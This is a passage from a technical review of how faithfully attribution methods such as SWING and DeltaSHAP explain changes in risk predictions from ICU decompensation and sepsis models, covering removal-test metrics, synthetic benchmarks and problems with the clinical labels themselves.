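In the previous section, three methods attributed +0.40, 0 and +0.10 to the same forward-filled value. The model there was a plain sum, so anyone can check the figures by hand. This isn't possible for a neural network, so researchers rely on two indirect tests. In a removal test, they replace measurements in order of attributed importance and record how the model's output changes. If an explanation is faithful, replacing the measurements it ranks highest should change the output a lot, and replacing those it ranks lowest should barely change it. In the other test, researchers use artificial data and know the right answer because they chose which input controls the label.

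### Removing one measurement at a time

In an invented model, a patient's risk rises by 10 percentage points in an hour. A higher lactate adds 20 points, a recovering blood pressure subtracts 15 and a faster heart rate adds 5. A faithful explanation ranks the three in that order, by the size of their effects.

The obvious test removes the top two inputs together and measures how much the change in risk shifts. Removing lactate and blood pressure turns the 10-point rise into a 5-point rise, a shift of only 5 points, because their contributions mostly cancel. Removing lactate and heart rate turns it into a 15-point fall, a shift of 25 points, so the wrong pair gets the higher score.

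Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) call this the "cancel out problem". Their solution is to remove measurements one at a time and add up the size of every movement along the way. If g(k) is the output after removing the k highest-ranked measurements, their cumulative prediction difference is

CPD(K) = |g(0) − g(1)| + |g(1) − g(2)| + … + |g(K−1) − g(K)|.

Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum for the lowest-ranked measurements. A faithful explanation should have a high CPD and a low CPP.

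CPD ignores the order of the measurements within the top K. Kim and colleagues therefore added an area version, AUPD, which is higher when the largest movements come first:

AUPD(K) = (1/2K) × Σ [CPD(k) + CPD(k−1)], for k = 1 to K.

AUPP is the matching version of CPP. The table gives scores for three rankings of the measurements in the invented example, based on removing either the top two measurements or the bottom one.

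| Ranking | Top two removed together | CPD | AUPD | CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure, heart rate | 5 | 35 | 18.75 | 5 |
| Lactate, heart rate, blood pressure | 25 | 25 | 16.25 | 15 |
| Blood pressure, lactate, heart rate | 5 | 35 | 16.25 | 5 |

Only AUPD differs between the first ranking and the third. The test also has to stop before removing all three measurements, because in this model removing them all gives a CPD of 40 in any order.

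Kim and colleagues' score measures the correlation between the attributions of the highest- and lowest-ranked measurements and the movements that follow their removal, so it depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order. In the example, attributions of 20, 15 and 5 would give a correlation of 1. Attributions of 30, 5 and 4 give the same ranking and so the same CPD, but their correlation is 0.78. Doubling every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged, so the score doesn't test whether the attributions add up to the right total.

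Two more scores, MPD and MPP, are calculated like CPD and CPP, but after averaging each measurement's attribution over the explanations of many neighboring hours. With a 48-hour window, the average includes explanations of predictions made up to 47 hours after the measurement, so MPD and MPP assess a ranking that no doctor would have had at the time.

### What to put in place of a removed value

A network needs a number in every cell, so removing a measurement means replacing it with another number. Kim and colleagues compared three substitutes on the decompensation task, using SWING's ranking each time. They also measured how unrealistic the altered records were by their distance from what a generative model of patient data would predict.

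| Substitute | CPD (× 1,000) | Unrealism score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Forward-filled value | 12.98 | 0.093 |

Replacing removed readings with zeros more than doubled the CPD. Depending on how the data are scaled, a zero can stand for a reading that no living patient has, such as a heart rate of 0 between two readings of 110. The network never trained on such records and may respond to them erratically. Its output then changes a lot whether or not the heart rate mattered, and that change raises the explanation's score. Kim and colleagues chose forward-filling for this reason.

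The comparison does not show how much of the extra movement comes from unrealistic inputs. A zero is usually further from the real reading than the previous hour's value, so even a well-behaved model would respond to it more strongly.

The figure of 12.98 is also hard to reconcile with the main results in the November 2025 preprint, which give SWING a CPD of 23.87 with apparently the same data, network and substitute. With 12.98, SWING would have ranked behind nine of the fourteen methods it beat in those results. A different sample of patients or number of removals could explain the gap, but the preprint doesn't mention either. A smaller inconsistency is that the preprint reports 32 input variables, but the 42 columns in its full list encode only 18.

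Forward-filling a removed value changes nothing if that value was already a copy of the one before it. This must happen often in the public sepsis data, where only about a fifth of the possible entries are real measurements. An explanation that ranks copies highly therefore gets a low CPD, even if the model does respond to an old result as it moves back through the window.

This can count against SWING too. In one example from the previous section, a measured 1 in hour 3 and a copy of it in hour 4 raised the score by 0.10, and SWING attributed the whole rise to the copy. Forward-filling the copy puts another 1 in its place, so the score doesn't change. Forward-filling the real measurement with the 0.5 before it changes the rise from 0.10 to 0.20. By this test only the real measurement matters, the reverse of SWING's attribution.

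### DeltaSHAP's gains of 62% and 33%

Kim and colleagues compared DeltaSHAP with eight other methods, using an LSTM for each task. DeltaSHAP explains only the newest hour, so they removed measurements only from that hour. They removed the top-ranked ones, up to a quarter of that hour's new measurements, and forward-filled the gaps.

The table gives the area scores, multiplied by 10,000, and the seconds needed to explain one prediction. DeepLIFT is related to Integrated Gradients and also compares the input with a reference. AFO (augmented feature occlusion) replaces a measurement with values drawn from the training data.

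| Method | AUPD, decompensation | AUPP, decompensation | AUPD, sepsis | Seconds, decompensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.59 | 3.04 | 3.68 | 0.02 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.95 | 14.35 | 2.24 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.46 | 14.51 | 2.28 | 0.04 |
| AFO | 13.08 | 15.14 | 3.27 | 39.62 |
| FIT | 12.60 | 16.16 | 2.15 | 0.12 |
| WinIT | 10.06 | 16.56 | 1.27 | 0.30 |

The paper's abstract reports a 62% gain in explanation quality and a 33% cut in running time on decompensation, but doesn't say what the comparison is with. The first figure matches DeltaSHAP's lead in AUPD over the runner-up, DeepLIFT, and the second matches the difference between 0.03 and 0.02 seconds. On sepsis, DeltaSHAP leads the runner-up, AFO, by only 13%. The *DeltaSHAP Poster* nevertheless applies the 62% to "clinical benchmarks including MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2019".

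DeltaSHAP's speed advantage over DeepLIFT is doubtful. The reported times, 0.02 and 0.03 seconds, are rounded to hundredths, so the saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Another table in the same paper lists DeltaSHAP at 0.05 seconds with the same settings, which would make it slower than DeepLIFT. DeltaSHAP is much faster than FIT and WinIT by either figure.

The gain in AUPD is small in clinical terms. With the multiplication undone, DeltaSHAP's top-ranked measurements changed the risk by an average of 0.23 percentage points, and DeepLIFT's by 0.14.

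Some of DeltaSHAP's lead comes from the test's design. Suppose an hour has 40 variables, of which staff measured eight. The test removes two variables from the top of the ranking and 34 from the bottom, which is the 32 without a new measurement plus a quarter of the eight with one. DeltaSHAP gives the 32 unmeasured variables an attribution of zero, so they rank last, and forward-filling them changes nothing. Only two of its 34 lowest-ranked variables can therefore change the output. A random ranking would put, on average, 6.8 of the eight measured variables in the bottom 34 and only 0.4 in the top two.

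So a method can do well here just by recognizing which values are new. That is useful to a doctor who wants to see new results, but it doesn't show that the method ranks them correctly.

Kim and colleagues also tested versions of DeltaSHAP with parts missing. Using zeros instead of forward-filled values as the reference lowered AUPD from 22.58 to 8.49, below six of the eight other methods. Using one random order of the measurements instead of 25 lowered it only to 22.14. Averaging over many orders therefore added just 2%, although this is how Shapley values capture interactions between measurements, which the paper suggests is why they helped. Most of DeltaSHAP's lead over the other methods depends on giving the explanation the same reference value as the test.

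DeltaSHAP did less well on scores that use the patients' true outcomes. To calculate these scores, Kim and colleagues removed the top-ranked measurements from every test example and recorded how much the model's accuracy changed. On decompensation, the average change in AUROC was 0.041 with FIT's ranking and 0.040 with DeltaSHAP's. FIT and AFO also did slightly better than DeltaSHAP on the change in AUPRC for sepsis.

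### Fifteen methods on both tasks

Kim and colleagues ran broader experiments in *Delta-XAI*, comparing SWING with the fourteen methods they had adapted and again using an LSTM for each task. They explained changes between adjacent hours and removed 50 of the roughly 2,000 values in the two windows. One hour has only about 40 columns, so the removals include values from earlier hours, unlike those in the DeltaSHAP test.

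The table shows five of the fifteen methods. TIMING, which Jang and colleagues introduced together with CPD, adds random masking to Integrated Gradients. All scores are multiplied by 1,000, and the best in each column is in bold. The first four score columns are for decompensation with a one-hour gap.

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower) | MPD (higher) | MPP (lower) | CPD, decompensation, 24-hour gap (higher) | CPD, sepsis (higher) |
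|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | **23.87** | **17.76** | 22.27 | 18.20 | 41.07 | **3.10** |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 16.14 | 29.46 | 45.75 | 2.68 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | **24.87** | 26.11 | not tested | 1.86 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | 7.11 | **12.07** | not tested | 0.71 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 16.50 | 27.19 | **58.83** | 2.73 |

Kim and colleagues report nine removal scores for each task, and SWING is the best of the fifteen methods on 13 of the 18 scores. It also has the highest correlation between attributions and movements, at 0.40 on decompensation and 0.32 on sepsis, compared with 0.17 and 0.11 for Integrated Gradients.

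When another method beats SWING, it is usually on a metric that averages explanations over neighboring hours. WinIT, which was built to capture delayed effects, has the best MPD on decompensation, and TIMING has the best MPD on sepsis. FIT has the best MPP on both tasks despite a very low CPD.

SWING's lead in CPD also depends on the time between the two predictions. At a six-hour gap, WinIT (52.98) and TIMING (52.76) are slightly ahead of SWING (51.46). At 24 hours, SWING ranks third in CPD among the five methods tested, but it still has by far the best CPP. This dependence matters for a doctor who wants to know what has changed since morning rounds, which is the comparison Hardt and colleagues had in mind.

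For the methods in the table, the scores are five to eleven times smaller on sepsis than on decompensation. This may be because the sepsis data contain more copied values, which the test cannot change, and because a model that predicts sepsis poorly may rarely change its score much. The differences on sepsis are tiny. SWING's 50 top-ranked values moved the change in risk by a total of 0.31 percentage points, and those of Integrated Gradients moved it by 0.27, compared with 2.4 and 1.3 points on decompensation. These totals are averages, and they are low partly because the risk changed by 10 points or more in only about 0.7% of the decompensation steps.

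SWING kept its lead in CPD when Kim and colleagues replaced the LSTM with other networks. With a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the data, SWING scored 44.02 and the runner-up, TIMING, scored 29.80. With a transformer, the scores were 25.50 and 22.53. WinIT came second with the LSTM but ranked below Integrated Gradients with the convolutional network.

With a 24-hour window, SWING's lead over WinIT is uncertain. SWING scored 19.33 with a standard error of 4.59 over five runs, and WinIT scored 16.75 with a standard error of 3.06. In the main comparison, the standard errors were mostly below 0.2.

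One result supports explaining the change directly. Dynamask, a method that learns which inputs it can mask, had a CPD of 0.14 when Kim and colleagues subtracted its explanation of the earlier score from that of the later one, and 11.72 when they used it to explain the change itself.

The paper also concludes that older gradient-based methods can outperform more recent ones. The evidence for this is stronger on sepsis, where Integrated Gradients has the fourth-highest CPD, than on decompensation, where it ranks eighth.

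The ranking of the other methods depends heavily on the details of the test. In the DeltaSHAP paper, FIT had a higher AUPD than WinIT on decompensation, 12.60 against 10.06. In *Delta-XAI*, with the same task and type of network, WinIT scored higher, 12.25 against 2.70. The two papers use different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. DeltaSHAP is not among the fifteen methods, so these experiments don't show whether it or SWING is more faithful.

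### How closely the test fits SWING

Kim and colleagues argue in the DeltaSHAP paper that clinicians need to know whether each measurement raised or lowered the risk. Neither paper's removal scores test this. Methods such as FIT and WinIT give only the size of an effect, so for fairness the *Delta-XAI* comparison dropped the signs from every method. In the invented example, an explanation that gave lactate −20, blood pressure +15 and heart rate −5 would get perfect scores even though every sign was wrong. A simple signed test would check whether removing a measurement with a positive attribution reduces the change in risk. The two papers' only evidence on signs comes from case studies judged by medical knowledge.

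Changhun Kim, Hyeongwon Jang and Eunho Yang wrote the paper on CPD and CPP and also co-wrote *Delta-XAI*, so the same small group developed both the methods and the scores. This is not improper, and *Delta-XAI* reports the scores on which SWING loses. SWING has a more specific advantage when removed values are forward-filled. It uses the patient's reading from an hour earlier as the baseline for each value, and forward-filling replaces a removed value with that same reading. SWING therefore estimates almost exactly the effect that the test measures, while Integrated Gradients estimates a different effect because it compares each value with zero.

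If a patient's blood pressure has been dangerously low for two days, each low reading may contribute a great deal to the risk compared with zero or a typical value, and Integrated Gradients could rank many of them highly. But if the test replaces one low reading with the equally low reading before it, the output barely changes. Comparing with the previous reading is sensible for explaining why the risk changed in the last hour. SWING also makes that comparison, which gives it an advantage on the test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how well SWING divides the change among the readings.

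This may explain why all fourteen of the older methods have a higher CPP than CPD on both clinical tasks, an odd result that Kim and colleagues do not discuss. If a method ranked values at random, its CPP and CPD should match on average, because its 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked values would move the output equally. Integrated Gradients, for instance, has a CPP of 33.55 and a CPD of 13.42 on decompensation, so by this comparison the values it ranks lowest affect the output more than those it ranks highest.

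Many of the fourteen methods probably give their top ranks to values that have stayed abnormal for hours, which pushes recently changed values further down. This is more likely than all fourteen being worse than chance at explaining a network. A random ranking in the table would have shown how much of each score reflects the test itself.

Kim and colleagues' experiments with altered versions of SWING give more reason to doubt that a higher CPD alone makes one explanation better than another. At a 24-hour gap, removing both SWING's use of past windows as baselines and its paths through the windows in between raised CPD from 41.07 to 45.82 but made CPP much worse, from 60.29 to 104.05. Another version, with two paths instead of four, had the best CPD of all the versions, at 55.01, even though it lacks completeness.

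### Artificial data with a planted cause

A dataset with a known answer avoids the problem of substitutes, because researchers can compare an explanation directly with the rule that produced the labels. *Delta-XAI* includes two such datasets. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed Switch-Feature for the paper that introduced FIT, and Leung and colleagues designed Delayed Spike for the paper on WinIT.

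In the Delayed Spike dataset, a spike in one of three series turns the label positive two steps later. If the model's risk jumps at step 12, the correct explanation is the spike at step 10, but a method that favors the newest values would choose step 12. The dataset therefore tests whether a method finds delayed effects, which DeltaSHAP can miss.

Switch-Feature also has three series, but the one that matters changes over time. A hidden state determines which series sets the probability of a positive label:

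P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the current value of the first series in state 1, the second in state 2 and the third in state 3. The state has a 95% chance of staying the same at each step. A correct explanation should move from one series to another when the state changes.

Kim and colleagues scored methods on these datasets with the same removal tests they used on the clinical data. The simplest alternative is to count how often a method ranks the right value highest. The table of results for Delayed Spike, again multiplied by 1,000, shows why relying on removal tests here loses information.

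| Method | CPD (higher is better) | AUPD (higher) | CPP (lower) | Correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 317.95 | 252.16 | 3.35 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 290.74 | 246.74 | 13.14 | 0.46 |
| DeepLIFT | 289.95 | 251.30 | 11.47 | 0.58 |
| TIMING | 327.29 | 199.72 | 261.30 | −0.01 |
| WinIT | 426.69 | 114.50 | 398.05 | −0.02 |

WinIT has the best CPD and the worst CPP. Its AUPD is barely a quarter of its CPD, so most of the change in the prediction came late in the 50 removals. If WinIT had consistently ranked the spike first, the change should have come at the start. SWING, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all have a low CPP and an AUPD close to their CPD, as expected of methods that rank the spike early. But these are inferences from the removal scores, and a count of correctly ranked spikes would have confirmed or refuted them.

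The removals are also less suited to this dataset. Each window has 40 steps and three series, so 50 removals cover about 40% of the values, compared with 2.4% in the decompensation data. Forward-filling replaces each removed value with the one before it. This removes the spike when the spike itself is replaced, but copies the spike forward when the ordinary value just after it is replaced. The copied spike may change the model's output even though the original value was irrelevant.

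On Switch-Feature, SWING and AFO have nearly equal CPDs of 536.43 and 533.94, with standard errors of 6 to 8. SWING has the highest correlation, at 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Integrated Gradients.

Even a direct comparison with the planted answer has limits, because that answer describes how the labels were generated, not what the network learned. In Switch-Feature, the state is hidden and a network can infer it only from the pattern of all three series, so a faithful explanation may assign importance to series that the planted answer marks as irrelevant.

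Switch-Feature is also a weak test of explanations for changes in the score, because the score may hardly change when the state switches. The series that matters averages 0.8 in states 1 and 3 and 1.0 in state 2, which the formula turns into probabilities of 0.69 and 0.73. The correct explanation of the score itself, however, changes completely at the switch. Delayed Spike is a better test because it has one clear jump with one cause.

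### A retest on data-center sensors

Only one of these studies, by Rajkumar and colleagues, is an outside retest of SWING, and it comes from a different field. They applied SWING to a model that detects faults in a data center from eight temperature-related channels. The sensor readings were artificial, at ten-second intervals over 48 hours, with faults added at chosen times. They mainly aimed to reduce how often SWING has to run, but they also compared its faithfulness with that of four other methods.

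They used 50 moments from the test data at which a fault was present. Each method ranked the 168 values in two adjacent windows, and the researchers replaced the top eight one after another with the average from the training data. Their score is the average reduction in the size of the change:

score = (1/8) × Σ (|Δ| − |Δ(k)|), for k = 1 to 8,

where Δ is the original change in the model's output and Δ(k) is the change after replacing the top k values. A positive score means that the replacements made the change smaller.

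| Method | Score | SWING minus this method (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.0261 | −0.0820 to −0.0078 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.0236 | −0.0768 to −0.0064 |
| LIME | 0.0106 | −0.0576 to −0.0009 |
| Integrated Gradients between adjacent windows | 0.0061 | −0.0641 to 0.0183 |
| SWING | −0.0154 | |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one input. SWING came last, and replacing the values it ranked highest made the change slightly larger on average. Rajkumar and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the claim that SWING is more faithful than the alternatives.

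The data also don't establish that SWING is less faithful. The 95% interval for each method's own score includes zero, so none of the five clearly reduced the change. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 50 moments as independent, although the moments come from a small number of faults and those within one fault resemble each other. The researchers also used only one trained network for this test and wrote their own version of SWING, which they had not checked numerically against the original.

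The score also has the cancellation problem that CPD was meant to solve. Suppose lactate adds 20 points to a patient's risk and blood pressure subtracts 25, for a net change of −5. A faithful method ranks blood pressure first. Removing it makes the net change +20, so the size of the change grows from 5 to 20 and the score is −15. A correct ranking can therefore get a negative score when large contributions oppose each other.

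The tests also differ in what they substitute for removed values. Rajkumar and colleagues used the training average, which is zero on their scale and so matches the reference in zero-baseline Integrated Gradients. That method beat SWING in their test, while SWING beat it on the clinical data, where the substitute was the previous reading. In both cases, the better of the two methods was the one whose baseline matched the substitute. DeltaSHAP's sharp drop without its forward-filled reference fits the same pattern.

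Starting their paths five steps back instead of one is less likely to explain the result. When Kim and colleagues made this change on decompensation at a 24-hour gap, CPD stayed almost the same (41.98 against 41.07), although CPP rose from 60.29 to 72.31.

In both studies, though, SWING took about 4.4 times as long as Integrated Gradients. Rajkumar and colleagues suggest that future work on finding the causes of faults could use artificial streams in which the faulty sensor is known. Such streams would also allow a test of SWING that needs no substitute values.

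## What the labels measure

A removal test compares an explanation only with the model it explains, so a method can do well even if the model has learned to predict the wrong thing. What a model learns depends on its labels. In both tasks, the labels are proxies for events that nobody recorded directly: the start of a physiological decline and the start of sepsis. When a label doesn't match the event, a faithful explanation sometimes shows a doctor that something is wrong with the model, but more often it repeats the error in a form that looks reasonable.

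### Rescued patients and limited treatment

Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at hour 20. Staff give fluids and norepinephrine, the pressure recovers, and the patient leaves the ICU alive three days later. Hospitals use early warning scores to catch this kind of decline. But in Harutyunyan and colleagues' benchmark, all of this patient's decompensation labels are 0, so an alarm at hour 20 counts as a false positive.

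A model trained on such labels estimates the chance of dying despite treatment. The better an ICU is at reversing a problem, the lower the risk an accurate model assigns to it. A drop in blood pressure that staff nearly always correct may barely raise the score, whereas deep coma, which they often cannot correct, may raise it sharply. A faithful explanation of the score would then give the drop in blood pressure a small attribution. This might surprise a doctor who had just seen the drop, and who could not tell from the explanation whether the model had missed an emergency or had correctly learned that such emergencies usually end well.

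The label also includes deaths that follow a decision by doctors and family to stop or withhold treatment. The hour of death then depends partly on when they decide. For example, two patients on ventilators might have identical readings at hour 36 and no prospect of recovery. One family agrees at hour 40 to remove the ventilator, and the patient dies at hour 44. The other family waits, and the patient dies at hour 90. The label at hour 36 is therefore 1 for the first patient and 0 for the second, and none of the 17 variables records the decision that caused the difference.

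Such decisions probably aren't random, so they do more than add noise. Families and doctors are more likely to stop treatment when a patient has a severe brain injury, for example, and four of the 17 variables come from the coma scale. A model may give a deeply unconscious patient a high risk partly because doctors often stop treating such patients. An explanation that attributes the risk to the coma score would be faithful, and doctors would find it plausible because deep coma is a bad sign in any case, but it wouldn't show that the risk partly reflects decisions to stop treatment. Hardt and colleagues found a normal tidal volume of 500 ml among the signs of high risk, which was easier to notice because a normal value looks odd there.

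*MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) addresses this problem by excluding patients who died shortly after entering the ICU, since those deaths might reflect withdrawal of care. This also removes patients who died quickly despite full treatment, and it keeps those whose treatment stopped in the second week. The decompensation benchmark makes no such exclusion, so a patient who dies at hour 20 contributes 16 positive hours whether or not care was withdrawn. A better label would separate deaths under full treatment from the rest, but that requires knowing when each decision to withdraw care was made.

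### Counting organ failure as well as death

The 2026 paper *LLM4EHR* changes the label so that it includes patients who decline and survive. It calculates the SOFA score every hour from the worst measurements of the previous 24 hours. A prediction at hour t is positive if, at some hour u within the next 24,

the patient dies, or SOFA(u) − SOFA(u−1) > 2.

The patient whose blood pressure collapsed at hour 20 would probably now count. Under the original SOFA score, even a low dose of norepinephrine scores three points for circulation. If the patient had no circulation points before, the total rises by three within the hour.

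About 20% of predictions are positive under this label, roughly ten times the 2.06% in the original benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because *LLM4EHR* uses the newer MIMIC-IV database and excludes stays shorter than 48 hours, but most of the positives must still come from SOFA rises. Deaths may supply almost none, because predictions stop 24 hours before the patient leaves the ICU. If a death counts as leaving, no prediction falls within the last day of a dying patient's life, and the task is only to predict organ failure.

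The new label has its own artifacts. *LLM4EHR* gives an organ 0 points if staff have not yet tested it. A first bilirubin result of 7 mg/dL, which scores three points, therefore counts as a sudden decompensation even if the patient had been jaundiced since admission. The positive labels cover the 24 hours before that test, so an explanation of a high risk score in those hours cannot include the bilirubin result. It would list whatever tends to precede a liver test, and would not show that the supposed event was a first measurement.

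Staff decisions also affect when the labeled event occurs. The hour of a death can depend on when doctors stop treatment. A SOFA score can rise because doctors start a treatment such as norepinephrine, so a doctor who starts it early creates an earlier event than one who waits, even if their patients are equally ill.

### Sepsis dated by a doctor's order

Doctors' decisions matter even more for the sepsis labels. Under the rule of Reyna and colleagues, onset is the earlier of a doctor's first suspicion of infection and the rise in the SOFA score. Take a patient whose SOFA score rises at hour 58, and vary only the hour at which a doctor first acts. (In each case, the patient later receives both the culture and the full course of antibiotics.)

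| Doctor first acts | Onset time | Label positive from |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 55 | 55 | 49 |
| Hour 50 | 50 | 44 |
| Hour 46 | 46 | 40 |
| Hour 45 | none | never |

The course of the illness is the same in every row, but the positive labels start at times ranging from hour 40 to hour 49. In the last row, the doctor acts 13 hours before the organs fail, which is one hour earlier than the rule allows, so the patient is labeled as free of sepsis. A patient also gets that label if prompt antibiotics prevent the organ failure, so good care can remove a patient from the positive cases, as it can with decompensation.

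A model that matched these labels would have to predict both when doctors will act and when organs will fail. Doctors usually act for good reasons, so much of the information that predicts their orders also predicts sepsis. But doctors may already have some of that information, and an alarm is of little use to them if they already suspect sepsis.

### How accurate a sepsis model is before treatment

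The best evidence on this point comes from a commercial product, the Epic Sepsis Model. It is part of medical record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). The model updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, and its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics.

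Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 77,582 stays at a university hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cutoff and checked how well these scores separated patients with sepsis from those without. They then repeated the check with the cutoff moved earlier.

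| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Septic patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the septic stays, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. Many of the successful predictions that made the model seem able to predict sepsis therefore came after doctors had begun to act. Excluding scores from after the blood culture order made the most difference, giving an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.61 when only scores from before the order for fluids were used. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic told Becker's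 Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the model in different workflows and published positive results.

Learning from doctors' suspicion of sepsis probably explains only part of the Epic model's fall to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its score fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before treatment, presumably because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, with less data. The Epic model's score fell by 0.15 between the same cutoffs, so the extra 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much it relied on orders.

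Taking the highest score may also understate the performance of both models. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, which leaves time for about 15 scores, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough for nearly 260. If the analysis included every score for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to reach a high one. This could explain how an AUROC fell below 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. But when Kamran and colleagues grouped septic patients by the amount of data available, Epic's model still did worse before treatment in every group.

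The PhysioNet sepsis task sets onset at the earlier of suspicion of infection and organ failure, so every hour before onset also comes before the antibiotics and culture that establish suspicion. A model trained on the PhysioNet data therefore cannot do well on those hours by detecting the effects of those antibiotics. In the Michigan hospital, by contrast, patients often met the sepsis criteria only after treatment had begun.

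A model trained on the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis data can learn doctors' suspicion of sepsis in two ways. Lactate is one of the challenge's 40 variables, and a lactate order was the first sign of treatment in 47.1% of the Michigan cases. The challenge's labels also stay positive after onset, so a model gets credit for recognizing patients whom doctors are already treating. Kim and colleagues' version of the task, in which the positive hours end at onset, avoids the second problem but not the first.

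Whether an explanation reveals that a model relies on doctors' decisions to order a test depends on the result. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises from 8% to 20% when a lactate result arrives, mainly because doctors tend to order the test when they are worried. If the lactate is normal, a faithful explanation lists a normal result as the main reason for the alarm, and a doctor will notice that this is odd. If the lactate is high, the same 12-point attribution looks medically reasonable, and the explanation does not separate the effect of the value from the effect of the order.

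### Different definitions, different patients

Sepsis-3 is only one way to identify sepsis in hospital records. Among 11,791 admissions to ICUs at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2012, the Sepsis-3 criteria identify 49.1% of patients as septic, the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identify 31.9%, and explicit diagnosis codes identify 9.0%. The patients with explicit codes were much sicker, and 30.1% of them died in hospital, compared with 14.5% of the Sepsis-3 group. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* also found that four sets of criteria gave different rates of sepsis in the same 286,759 hospital visits in St. Louis.

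The PhysioNet data from the same Boston hospital also follow Sepsis-3, but only 8.8% of those patients have sepsis. Much of the difference is probably because the challenge excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering the ICU. In the group with the 49.1% rate, six in ten patients were already suspected of having an infection when they arrived. The challenge also required 72 hours of continuous antibiotics, which would lower the rate further. A model trained on the PhysioNet labels therefore learns to predict sepsis that appears during an ICU stay, and its explanations may not apply to the more common patients who arrive with it.

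Sepsis-3 also doesn't specify the hour of onset. Researchers have used the time of the SOFA rise, the time infection was suspected, or the earlier of the two, as the challenge does. On MIMIC-III, the number of septic admissions ranges from 867 to 2,178 depending on this choice and the exclusions that go with it. A model's AUROC varies by up to about 0.06, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of three types of model under a fixed definition (0.01 to 0.05). Using the earlier time gives the lowest AUROC, partly because more patients then have onset in the first four hours and are excluded, and those patients seem easier to predict. The differences shrink when the same patients are used under each definition.

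For the patient who starts antibiotics at hour 50 and has a SOFA rise at hour 58, the challenge's labels turn positive at hour 44. If onset meant the SOFA rise alone, they would turn positive at hour 52. If the patient develops a fever at hour 45 and the predicted risk jumps, the jump is a correct warning under the challenge's definition but a false alarm under the SOFA-only definition. The explanation of the jump is the same in both cases. To see the effect of the definition, a researcher would have to train a second model on the other labels and compare the two models' explanations. The model trained on suspicion of infection might respond more to fever and the white-cell count, and the one trained on organ failure more to creatinine and platelets.

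### Would the 2025 SOFA revision move the labels?

Sepsis-3 was still the current definition in mid-2026, according to Sainaghi, Rizzi and colleagues (2026), but the SOFA score it depends on changed in October 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) describes the new version, which changes the thresholds and adds modern organ-support treatments. ReachMD reports that when researchers scored the same patients both ways, 49% kept the same total, 40% scored lower and 11% scored higher.

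*Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions of the SOFA score to 74,615 ICU patients with suspected infection in the United States and the Netherlands, keeping the other Sepsis-3 criteria the same.

| Sepsis according to | Share of patients | Died in the ICU |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 45.17% | 15.63% |
| SOFA-2 only | 6.84% | 9.23% |
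| Original SOFA only | 3.54% | 8.31% |
| Neither | 44.45% | 6.71% |

The original SOFA score and SOFA-2 give nine patients in ten the same sepsis label. Switching to SOFA-2 would remove the label from about 7% of the patients who are septic under the original score and add new cases equal to 14% of that group. The timing changes more often than the label. Among patients who are septic under both versions, the SOFA rise falls in the same hour for 61%, earlier under SOFA-2 for 23% and later for 16%.

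Probably fewer than 39% of the PhysioNet onset times would move, because the SOFA rise sets the onset time only when it comes before the suspicion of infection. For the patient who starts antibiotics at hour 50, moving the SOFA rise from hour 58 to hour 55 would not change the onset time. Zhu and colleagues also allowed a longer interval between the SOFA rise and the suspicion than the challenge does. The public PhysioNet files lack much of the data that the rule needs, so nobody can calculate the exact effect from them. The published labels therefore still depend on the old score.

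SOFA-2 also makes some points depend more on what staff do. The original score gives three or four points for breathing if blood oxygen is low enough relative to the oxygen supplied, but SOFA-2 gives that many only if the patient is also on advanced breathing support. A low dose of norepinephrine drops from three points to two. Under the redefined decompensation label in *LLM4EHR*, the patient who collapsed at hour 20 might go back to having only negative labels, because starting the drug at that dose would no longer raise the score by more than two points on its own. The original decompensation label, which counts only deaths, would not change.

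### When treatment makes the readings look better

Treatment distorts the inputs as well as the labels. Vasopressors such as norepinephrine are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 at 10:00, staff start norepinephrine, and the pressure is 70 at 11:00. The patient is still in shock and now depends on the drug. Neither task's standard inputs include vasopressors, so the model receives the rise from 55 to 70 without any record of the drug that caused it.

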